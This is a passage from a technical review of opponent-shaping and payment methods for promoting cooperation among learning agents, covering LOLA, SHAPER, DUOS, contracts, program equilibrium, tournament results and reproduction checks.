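A model could sign a contract voluntarily and still end up worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates. Claude's score varied greatly between runs, but the result shows that unanimous consent protects agents only if they can judge what they are signing. Requiring it also doesn't guarantee an agreement, since rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium.

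The experiment assumes that contracts are enforced. The software tracks every action and applies the payments to the players' scores, so a model that has signed can't hide a defection or refuse to pay. Points are also worth the same to both sides. Tewolde and colleagues note that this is often untrue of real transfers, such as handing over an object with sentimental value. Repeated play requires no payments or binding commitments, but players must be able to see what their partners did and expect to meet them again.

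## What each method must observe, know or enforce

Experiments so far often rely on the game's software to enforce contracts, supply an opponent's parameters, report its rewards or restart it. The table shows what each method needs and when. "Practice" marks something needed only for training before deployment. "Updates" marks something needed as long as agents change their policies, which they may keep doing after deployment. "Always" marks something needed even when every policy is fixed.

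| Method | Opponent's actions or their effects | Opponent's rewards | Opponent's policy or parameters | Opponent's learning rule | Resettable opponent | Payment channel | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, SOS, COLA, POLA | Always | Updates | Updates | Updates | No | No | No |
| LOLA or POLA with an opponent model | Always | Updates | Estimated | Updates | No | No | No |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Always | Updates | No | No | No | No | No |
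| Reciprocator | Always | Updates | No | No | No | No | No |
| M-FOS, matrix games | No | No | Always | No | Practice | No | No |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | Always | Always | No | No | Practice | No | No |
| The Good Shepherd, SHAPER, COALA-PG | Always | No | No | No | Practice | No | No |
| Discovered update rule | Always | Practice | Practice | No | Practice | No | No |
| Fixed reward exchange | No | Updates | No | No | No | Updates | Updates |
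| Gifts as actions | No | No | No | No | No | Updates | No |
| LIO | Updates | Updates | Updates | Updates | No | Updates | No |
| MATE | No | No | No | No | No | Updates | Updates |
| DRIVE | No | Updates | No | No | No | Updates | Updates |
| Traded reward shares | No | Updates | No | No | No | Updates | Updates |
| Contracts | Updates | No | No | No | No | Updates | Updates |

A method can also need more in practice than its description suggests. Lee and colleagues list what each method in their tournament receives during play. Their version of Reciprocator receives the opponent's policy and payoffs, and plays 2,048 unscored practice matches against that policy before each update. Each match has 20 rounds, so it plays 40,960 practice rounds for every 20 scored rounds.

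### Access to a rival's parameters and rewards

Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that agents in adversarial settings usually hide their parameters. An agent has a reason to reveal them only if it expects to gain from being shaped, and once it does, it can't choose which kind of shaper will use them. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners gained from facing LOLA, but M-FOS left them worse off than if they had always defected.

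Rewards are easier to disclose but also easier to misstate. In the favour game from the LOLA section, a shaper that knows agent 2's true costs can return barely more than a third of its favours, which leaves agent 2 with almost no net gain. If agent 2 claims that a favour costs it 2 instead of 1, and the shaper believes this, the shaper returns two thirds of the favours. Agent 2 then earns 1 and the shaper about 2.33. Any method that calculates an opponent's incentives from its stated rewards gives the opponent this reason to exaggerate its costs.

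SHAPER, COALA-PG and the update rule discovered by Lee and colleagues avoid the problem after training, because they need nothing from the opponent beyond its observed play. But all three must first be trained against simulated opponents.

### When the opponent learns differently or not at all

A LOLA agent gives up reward now because it expects the opponent's next learning step to make up for the loss. If the opponent's policy is fixed, it never takes that step. Suppose agent 2 does favours half the time whatever happens, and a LOLA agent with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 starts by returning half of them. The shaping term outweighs the lost reward at every point, so the LOLA agent ends up returning every favour. It earns 1.00 per round but would have earned 1.50 by returning none.

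A learned shaper also depends on changes in both its own policy and its opponent's. Lee and colleagues' rule led a naive learner to cooperate in 93 per cent of rounds by the fiftieth match of the IPD. When they repeated the experiment with the rule's final policy fixed from the start, the same learner cooperated in only 14 per cent. The cooperation therefore came from how the policy changed between matches, and an opponent with a fixed policy could not have responded to those changes.

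Whether deployed agents learn during an interaction depends on who trains them. Foerster and colleagues give the example of a fleet of self-driving cars whose owner periodically trains a new policy on data from the whole fleet and sends it to the cars. Between updates, another car's actions cannot change the policy.

Pooling the data also weakens each shaper's influence. If agent 2 in the favour game plays only a tenth of its games against the shaper but learns from all of them, the shaper's effect on agent 2's gradient falls to a tenth. The learning rate at which shaping outweighs the immediate loss then rises from 0.067 to 0.67, or to 6.7 if only one game in a hundred is against the shaper.

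In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, both language models had their weights updated as they played, which made shaping possible. A model with fixed weights can adapt only in its context. The in-context agents of Weis and colleagues learned to exploit that kind of adaptation in the IPD, so a model with fixed weights can still be shaped, but not through the weight updates that LOLA predicts.

### More than two agents

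*Leading the Pack*, by Souly and colleagues, extends SHAPER to groups of three to five players in four games. In its version of the IPD, a player always gains 1 by defecting, and each other player who cooperates adds 2 to that player's reward. In Snowdrift, only one player needs to clear the road for everyone to benefit. The Stag Hunt and a tragedy of the commons require several contributors, and those who contribute nothing still share the benefit.

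A single SHAPER among naive learners raised total reward more than LOLA did in most of the games. But as the number of players grew, both methods lost their advantage over a group of naive learners.

One possible reason is that a shaper takes one action that affects everybody, so it can't reward one player and punish another at the same time. Suppose that, under the IPD payoffs, the shaper cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the last round, and the others don't respond to one another. With three players, an extra cooperator raises that probability by a half, which is worth 1 to that player and exactly covers the cost of cooperating. With five players, the increase is worth only 0.5, which is less than the cost. A stricter shaper could cooperate only when everyone else had cooperated in the last round, but then a player has no reason to cooperate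 while anyone else is defecting.

Games that need a majority were harder still. In a five-player Stag Hunt with three hunters, each hunter nets 0.6 and each of the other two players gets 3.6. A shaper gains from making others hunt, but even if it hunts too, it has to get two others to accept the worse role. Difficulty depends on the threshold as well as the number of players. The tragedy of the commons needed three contributors with either four or five players. Players acting at random reach three 31 per cent of the time with four players and 50 per cent with five, so the larger game was easier to explore.

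Adding shapers helped in Snowdrift, where they could leave the work to the remaining naive learners. In the IPD, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when they became the majority. More shapers did not generally help in the Stag Hunt or the tragedy of the commons, although two shapers in a group of three did coordinate, with one contributing and the other free-riding. These shapers had trained as a group and never met shapers from other groups, so their coordination relied on joint training, which separate designers would have to arrange.

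*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for Advantage Alignment with more than two agents. The formula requires an estimate of every other agent's advantage and adds these estimates together, so the extra term is zero if an action helps one agent by 3 and harms another by 3. The shaper therefore can't direct its response at whichever agent treated it badly.

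### Transferring and comparing rewards

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that a training program supplies, so one agent can't give a reward to another unless whoever trains the recipient has agreed to count it. A practical version of reward sharing would probably use money, with each owner deciding how much reward their agent gets for a given payment.

Payments also change behavior only through learning. A network with fixed weights behaves the same whether or not a payment arrives, so the table lists payments under "updates". An agent that learned to clean for pay would keep cleaning if the payments stopped, but its owner would then have a reason to retrain it. Language models can be an exception, because they can read the terms of a payment in a prompt and respond without changing their weights.

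Suppose an agent values each unit of reward it receives from another agent at v units of its own. If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma keep 60 per cent of their rewards, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 1.8 + 1.2v and defecting is worth 3. Cooperation therefore needs v to be at least 1, so an agent that values received reward even slightly less than its own will defect. If both agents keep half, v can fall to two thirds.

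A contract with a large fine can work even if the parties have only a rough idea of how much each values payments. An agent gains at most 2 by defecting, so a fine of 2.5 deters it if it values each unit it pays at 0.8 or more, while a fine of 10 deters it if it values each unit at 0.2 or more. However, a larger fine also does more harm when imposed by mistake.

The value of a reward may also change over time. Altmann and colleagues list noisy sensors, worn hardware and shifts in market demand among the possible causes. DRIVE's guarantee covers only changes that affect every agent alike, so it would not cover the failure of one agent's sensor.

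### False reports and who checks them

When agents report their own rewards, each gains by reporting less than it earned. A lone defector that keeps 60 per cent of its 5 points ends up with 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. If it reports only 3 points, it gives away 1.2 instead of 2 and keeps 3.8, so defecting again earns more than cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner can detect the false report because its own payoff of 0 means the other agent defected. In Harvest, an agent with a limited view may not know how many apples another has eaten.

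An agent can also misreport how many agents there are. In the three-player game from the section on fixed proportions, each player keeps 0.6 of its reward and gives 0.2 to each of the others, which is just enough for cooperation. If one player registers a second identity, each player splits the reward it gives away three ways instead of two. The two honest players then get only 0.4 from cooperating, compared with 0.6 from defecting, so they stop cooperating even though they have followed the rules.

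Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023), in *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, report that schemes for rewarding cooperation in these networks are often vulnerable to misreporting and to Sybil attacks, which use false identities. Their protocol combines participants' local evaluations of one another and limits what a selfish participant can gain without giving anything up. They deployed it to 27,259 internet users and simulated a blockchain network. The result is encouraging for systems where users exchange a measurable service, but the participants were not learning agents exchanging rewards.

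Contracts based on actions are easier to check than shares in reward. An inspector can count the waste an agent has removed without knowing what the agent's training program rewards. Traded shares and fixed exchanges require someone to verify the reward itself, which may mean inspecting a company's accounts or its training system. That can conflict with privacy, which *MEDIATE* lists as a likely requirement of real applications. Its agents agree on a token value by decentralised consensus, but this doesn't establish that the information behind the value was true.

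### Whether the assumptions already solve the problem

Agents that can read each other's policies may not need to shape each other. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) reviews work on program equilibrium, where each player submits a computer program to play a game once, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

The simplest cooperative program checks whether the opponent's code is identical to its own, cooperates if so and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it are in equilibrium, because if either switched to another program, the opponent's program would defect. But two companies are unlikely to write exactly the same code, and a difference in one irrelevant line would make both programs defect.

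A more robust program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result. When two copies play each other, each simulation may start another, but after about 100 steps on average, one cooperates outright and every earlier step copies it. εGroundedFairBot cooperates with a program that always defects only 1 per cent of the time, so the defector earns about 1.04, whereas a cooperator would earn 3. Other programs cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them.

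The same objection applies to payments. A contract that fines defection by more than 2 has much the same effect as a promise to cooperate, so agents that can sign one could perhaps promise to cooperate directly. Conitzer and Oesterheld also discuss disarmament, in which players take turns verifiably giving up some of their options. Disarmament requires no payments, but the order matters. If one agent in the prisoner's dilemma gives up defection first, the other can defect and earn 5.

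This objection is persuasive for LOLA with full access to parameters and for contracts with perfect enforcement, because in both cases the experimenter has supplied something that would be enough for cooperation by itself. It is less persuasive against SHAPER or COALA-PG, which do not need to read their opponents' policies or bind those opponents to an agreement.

Program equilibrium assumes that the people who submit the programs already know which program to choose. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this leaves unanswered how an agent would learn or reason its way to such a program. Reading a neural network's weights also doesn't immediately reveal what the network will do. With payments, a third party can hold a deposit and release it after checking what happened, without controlling the agent's later actions. Payments can also compensate an agent that does worse under the best joint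 plan, such as the cars that let the ambulance pass.

### Learning between transparent opponents

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) tested whether learning agents could find programs like εGroundedFairBot for themselves. Each agent learned four probabilities: how often to predict the opponent's action, and how often to cooperate after making no prediction, after predicting cooperation and after predicting defection. Each had to act without a prediction at least 0.1 per cent of the time, so that the chain of predictions would end. The agents updated after each single-round game.

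Naive learners defected in the prisoner's dilemma despite this access. Even when they started close to εGroundedFairBot, their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred updates. Against an opponent that nearly always reciprocates, it is slightly better to cooperate unconditionally than to risk copying a predicted defection. As the learners moved toward unconditional cooperation, they gave each other less reason to cooperate. LOLA agents kept reciprocating, so the shaping term sustained reciprocation when transparency alone had not.

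Hutter also varied the look-ahead rate while keeping the agents' actual learning rate at 1. In both games, the payoffs were 30 each for mutual cooperation, 40 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Mutual defection gave 10 each in the prisoner's dilemma and −30 each in Chicken. The table shows average payoffs for LOLA agents after 1,000 updates, in the order of the rates listed.

| Look-ahead rates | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
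|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 28.8 each | 22.5 each |
| 3 and 3 | 29.8 each | 21.2 each |
| 3 and 1 | 29.4, 29.6 | 33.0, 9.8 |
| 3 and 10 | 29.1, 28.7 | 39.4, 1.0 |
| 30 and 30 | 23.9 each | 19.7 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated over a wide range of assumed rates, and neither gained much from assuming a different one. In Chicken, they did little better than naive learners, which always end up with one swerving and the other going straight, for an average of 20. LOLA agents usually both swerved at some intermediate rates, but SOS agents did no better than naive learners, whatever the rate. An agent with a well-chosen rate could take nearly everything from one with a poorly chosen rate.

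Both players in the prisoner's dilemma want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but in Chicken each prefers a different equilibrium. The players can't settle who should give way just by reading each other's policies. Conitzer and Oesterheld identify the same difficulty in repeated games, where the folk theorem allows many equilibria.

Incorrect predictions could make matters worse. In the game of chicken, both LOLA and SOS agents learned to crash when they used high look-ahead rates and the first-order expansion. When both drivers are going straight, each would gain by swerving but keeps going because it predicts that the other is about to swerve.

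Hutter treats the choice of learning rule as a game between the designers. In the tandem game, two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. LOLA was therefore the better choice whatever the other designer chose, which left the designers in a prisoner's dilemma. These experiments used exact gradients and very small policies, so they are a favourable test of what access can achieve.

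### The call for more realistic assumptions

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, a call for research proposals, asks for realistic models of how and where agents could compensate one another, for example with money. It also asks for secure ways to make commitments and for systems that let third parties enforce norms. The foundation does not expect to fund work that has agents share rewards or that requires control over every agent's design or training. That would exclude training on a common reward and probably COLA, which relies on a matching opponent.

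The foundation is most interested in methods that produce high total reward if everyone adopts them, that nobody then has a reason to abandon, and that still work when some agents don't adopt them. SOS fails the second criterion in the tandem game because a designer gains by switching to LOLA. DRIVE has trouble with the second and third because agents can withhold their reports. The foundation also warns in its call that shaping and payments between agents could do harm, and it will not fund a project if it expects the added risks to outweigh the benefits.

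## Tests against unfamiliar learners and attempts at reproduction

Most of the cooperation between shapers so far came from agents that trained together or used the same method. Designers working separately would often deploy different methods, and Lee and colleagues ran tournaments to test what happens when agents using different methods meet. They first tried to reproduce the published results of the methods they entered. They also entered their own method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping).

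### A learned update rule

A naive learner changes its policy by taking a gradient step. DUOS replaces that step with a neural network, the update rule, which decides after every match how the policy should change. In the matrix games, DUOS plays memory-one strategies. For each of the five situations, the rule reads:

- how often the situation arose in the last match
- how often the opponent then cooperated
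- the agent's own probability of cooperating
- the agent's average reward

The rule also takes the agent's own payoff table as input and keeps a memory of earlier matches. For each situation, it outputs a number between −1 and 1, which DUOS adds to the log-odds of cooperating, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of cooperating. If p is 0.5, adding 1 to the log-odds raises p to 0.73, and adding 1 again raises it to 0.88.

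After training, the learning rule stays fixed, and DUOS starts from a new random policy against each opponent. It never sees the opponent's policy, parameters or rewards.

Training required more information. Lee and colleagues simulated series of 100 matches and, after each update, calculated the exact value of the agent's policy, which also depends on the opponent's policy. They also added random noise to the rule's outputs. Suppose the noise turns a change of 0.2 into 0.5. Training then moves the rule towards larger changes in similar circumstances if the agent earns more in later matches than it did in three other series with the same starting policies, and away from them if it earns less. Like M-FOS, this method doesn't require differentiating through the opponent's learning.

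At first, 40 per cent of the training weight went to games against copies of DUOS, 40 per cent to games against naive learners, and the rest to games against opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In games between copies, each copy was credited with the average of their two rewards, which favours cooperation between copies.

Lee and colleagues then trained exploiters, opponents that maximise their own reward against the current rule, and added them to the training mixture. After they had repeated this six times, a newly trained exploiter could win 0.14 per round in matching pennies, down from 0.38. In the IPD, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

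### Different shapers in the IPD

Each pair of entrants played 50 matches of 20 rounds, repeated 128 times for every pair of training runs. DUOS had no advantage in information. SHAPER also relied on observed play, M-FOS received the opponent's policy, and the versions of LOLA and POLA with opponent models had the opponent's payoffs. The table shows the row agent's average reward per round for some entrants. "M-FOS, history" is a version that received only the actions from the last match.

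| | M-FOS | M-FOS, history | SHAPER | LOLA | DUOS | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | – | 1.05 | 1.42 | 1.66 | 2.00 | 3.88 |
| M-FOS, history | 1.04 | – | 1.38 | 1.36 | 2.09 | 3.13 |
| SHAPER | 1.35 | 1.29 | – | 1.92 | 2.13 | 3.53 |
| LOLA | 1.53 | 1.31 | 1.77 | – | 2.76 | 2.90 |
| DUOS | 1.73 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 2.58 | 2.93 | 3.96 |
| Naive | 1.08 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 2.60 | 0.90 | – |

The two versions of M-FOS ended up close to mutual defection, where each player scores 1. The six older shapers in this group, which include POLA and a reconstruction of COALA-PG, averaged 1.37 against one another, and none scored more than 1.92 in any pairing. All six would have done better if both players had cooperated at random half the time, which gives each player an average of 2.25.

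Much of this is probably because M-FOS, SHAPER and the reconstructed COALA-PG had trained only against naive learners and so had learned to exploit. When Lee and colleagues instead trained two M-FOS agents with Lu and colleagues' self-play curriculum, the agents earned 2.99 each.

DUOS cooperated with copies of itself, including copies from separate training runs, and each copy earned 2.93. Against a naive learner, DUOS earned 3.96 and the learner 0.90, less than the learner would have earned by always defecting. By the last match, the learner cooperated in nearly every round, while DUOS did so in only 16 per cent. The learner's steps were two and a half times as large as any in DUOS's training, so the rule could handle an unfamiliar learning rate.

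DUOS had the highest average in the IPD, at 2.18, followed by LOLA at 1.96. Without the games against the naive learner, its lead shrinks to 1.93 against 1.83. DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. An agent's score is its own reward, so beating an opponent 2.10 to 1.30 scores lower than mutual cooperation at 3 each.

### Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game

Lee and colleagues tested DUOS in Chicken using the rule it had learned in the IPD, without retraining it. M-FOS and SHAPER had learned to go straight because naive learners gave way to them. DUOS did not give way, so most of these games ended in crashes. DUOS earned 0.11 against M-FOS, which earned 0.30, and 0.07 against SHAPER, which earned 0.27. Any of these agents could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by swerving. The naive learner swerved and came second in the tournament with an average of 1.53, ahead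 of every shaper except Reciprocator.

A version of DUOS trained on Chicken learned to give way. In a field without SHAPER, its average reward rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but it dropped from first place to third because M-FOS's average rose from 1.60 to 2.31. A designer who cares only about reward would prefer the version that gives way, and that choice makes an aggressive agent more rewarding for other designers. A newly trained exploiter also gained far more from the version that gives way than from the one that refused to swerve.

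Unfamiliar shapers did much better in Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome. M-FOS and SHAPER each earned 3.97 out of a possible 4. DUOS, again using its IPD rule, came fifth with 3.42, although it earned more than its opponent in every pairing. It could earn more only by hunting hare while its opponent hunted stag, which yields less than hunting stag together.

The Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to change each probability separately, so Lee and colleagues gave DUOS an ordinary policy gradient step and let the rule scale it by a number between −1 and 1. The number could differ according to which coin each player had last taken. Training set it to almost exactly 1 in every case, so DUOS became an ordinary policy gradient learner and did no shaping. It came third of five and earned less than M-FOS and SHAPER when it played them. Lee and colleagues suggest that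 the rule's form is too restrictive. Two DUOS agents had the best self-play result in the tournament, but they averaged only 0.014 points per step, barely above the zero that agents get by taking every coin.

### What the overall ranking depends on

To combine the five games, Lee and colleagues rescaled the results so that the best entrant in each game scored 1 and the worst scored 0. DUOS came first with an average of 0.82, ahead of SHAPER at 0.71, M-FOS at 0.61 and the naive learner at 0.39. Only these four played all five games, and DUOS won only the IPD.

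The rescaled scores also depend heavily on which learners take part, so a different set of opponents could produce a different winner. When SHAPER joined the Chicken tournament, the naive learner's average reward fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its rescaled score rose from 0.20 to 0.87 because other learners lost more.

The study is a preprint that has not completed peer review. Lee and colleagues designed the winning method, DUOS, just as Foerster and colleagues designed LOLA, which ranked first in their own IPD tournament. Lee and colleagues also chose the match length, trained DUOS with it and adapted several competitors to it. But they published the results of every pairing, including DUOS's losses, and reported that adding SHAPER to two of the games reduced DUOS's lead. The finding that older shapers do badly against one another is less exposed to this conflict of interest than the ranking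 is, though it still depends on how Lee and colleagues rebuilt and trained those shapers.

### Which published results survived

Lee and colleagues set the pass marks for their reproduction checks before running them. The table covers some of the main results.

| Method and test | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA with exact gradients, IPD | Published reward of −1.06 | −1.04 |
| M-FOS against a naive learner, IPD | Within 0.1 of −0.51 | About −0.48 in both runs |
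| M-FOS self-play curriculum, Coin Game | At least 15.4 in two of three runs | One of three runs passed |
| SHAPER, IPD with shorter matches | Average reward of 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Reciprocator, IPD | Five of eight runs | None with the paper's formula, all eight with the released code |
| LOQA, IPD | Two of three runs | One of three with the paper's settings, none of three with the released code's settings |
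| Advantage Alignment, IPD | Published pattern of cooperation | None of six runs |

LOQA and Advantage Alignment were left out of the tournaments because they failed these checks, so the ranking provides no evidence of how they compare with DUOS.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the Advantage Alignment result. If the rebuilt method worked half the time, six failures in a row would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. But the rebuilt version may itself be faulty. Duque and colleagues released no code for their IPD experiment and did not print its payoffs, so Lee and colleagues adapted LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs. The method has also worked elsewhere, including in the language models that Piche and colleagues trained. The failed checks therefore cast doubt on one published experiment more than on the method as a whole.

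The evidence on LOQA is more ambiguous. A method that worked in two thirds of runs would still pass at most one of three tests about a quarter of the time. It would fail all three only 4 per cent of the time, so the result with the released settings is more worrying.

SHAPER's shortfall means something different, because Lee and colleagues tested the effect of retraining rather than simply repeating Khan and colleagues' experiment. A SHAPER agent trained on Khan and colleagues' longer matches earned 3.63 in those matches but only 2.67 in the tournament's shorter format. Lee and colleagues tested whether retraining in the shorter format would recover at least half of that loss, but it recovered only about 31 per cent.

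The reconstruction of COALA-PG learned to shape naive learners even faster than the original, but it did not reproduce the cooperation that came from training in a mixed pool. That cooperation is part of the evidence that extortion can lead to cooperation. The reconstruction may contain an error, since no code has been released for the original. The results of Weis and colleagues with in-context agents support the same explanation using a different method, but several researchers worked on both that study and the COALA-PG study.

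LOLA's results also vary outside the games in which it first succeeded. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) tested it in a different game with 128 combinations of learning rate, look-ahead rate and version of the update, running each combination five times for 30,000 steps. A few combinations clearly led to cooperation, but they did not do so reliably with new random seeds. Reproducing LOLA's result in the standard IPD is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another game without a lot of tuning.

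### Would self-interested designers adopt a shaper?

The tournament results also describe a game between designers of the kind Hutter studied. If two designers can choose only between DUOS and a naive learner for the IPD, and both choose the naive learner, their learners earn about 1 each.

| | Other designer chooses naive | Other designer chooses DUOS |
|---|---|---|
| Choose naive | About 1 | 0.90 |
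| Choose DUOS | 3.96 | 2.93 |

DUOS is the better choice in both cases, and if both designers choose it, each does much better than with naive learners. Neither designer would gain by switching to another method in the IPD tournament, since none earned more than 2.76 against DUOS. The same holds in Chicken and Stag Hunt. But designers could also build an agent specifically to exploit DUOS. Against DUOS in the IPD, the exploiters that Lee and colleagues trained earned only 0.08 more per round than tit-for-tat did, even though they could see DUOS's current policy.

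The results in the Coin Game were less favourable. Against DUOS, SHAPER earned 0.127 per step, while another copy of DUOS earned 0.014, so a designer would gain by switching to SHAPER. If all designers switched, they would get the lowest self-play score in the tournament.

Researchers have studied a similar question with evolutionary models of whole populations, in which learning rules that earn more become more common. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compared two rules that repeatedly try small changes to a strategy. The selfish rule keeps a change if it raises the player's own payoff. The alternative usually keeps changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the players earn similar amounts, and changes that narrow the gap between their payoffs when they don't.

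In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation. Most pairs reached it when at least one player used the alternative rule. Starting from mutual defection, that player begins to cooperate conditionally because this can raise the total payoff. Once its strategy makes cooperation the best reply, the selfish learner begins to cooperate too.

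The alternative does better when players learn for longer before selection compares their payoffs. Selfish learning won when players had fewer than about 20 learning steps. With more than about 60, the alternative could start as a small minority and take over. A designer who judges an agent by its early results might reject a rule that would earn more later. DUOS doesn't seem to have this problem in the IPD, where it ranked first after ten matches.

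The alternative rule did not always win. In some games, including certain versions of snowdrift (which has the same structure as Chicken), selfish learners already reached the highest total payoff but divided it unequally. Selection acted only on average payoffs, so fairness gave the alternative rule no advantage.

This is indirect evidence about shapers, because no shaper competed and the alternative rule's objectives are fairness and total payoff. Using the rule also requires knowing how a trial strategy would affect both players' payoffs.

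McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Cooperating was the most profitable reply to each program. People cooperated in about 31 per cent of the first three rounds. By the end, the rate had risen to 85 per cent against a strongly generous program but only to 33 per cent against a strongly extortionate one. An extorting shaper may therefore earn less from people than tests on naive learners suggest. The difference in cooperation disappeared when people knew beforehand that they were playing a computer.

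Selection can also favour learning rules that make everyone worse off. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) studied how strongly players respond to payoff differences when they consider switching between cooperation and defection. In most prisoner's dilemmas, more responsive learners earned more than their opponents and became more common. But they were also better at finding the gain from defecting, so the population's average payoff fell.

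In many snowdrift games, a less responsive learner could do better. In one example, such a learner in its less preferred equilibrium would switch 45 per cent of the time when it had the chance, even though switching would lose it 0.1. A more responsive opponent then tends to give way, which moves the pair to the less responsive learner's preferred equilibrium. Selection therefore stopped favouring greater responsiveness beyond a certain point. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, modelled animals that learn by reinforcement while competing for resources, and found that selection readily produced learners with biased estimates of their actions' value. In many cases, it also favoured different learning rules within the same population, so competition between designers might not lead them all to the same method.
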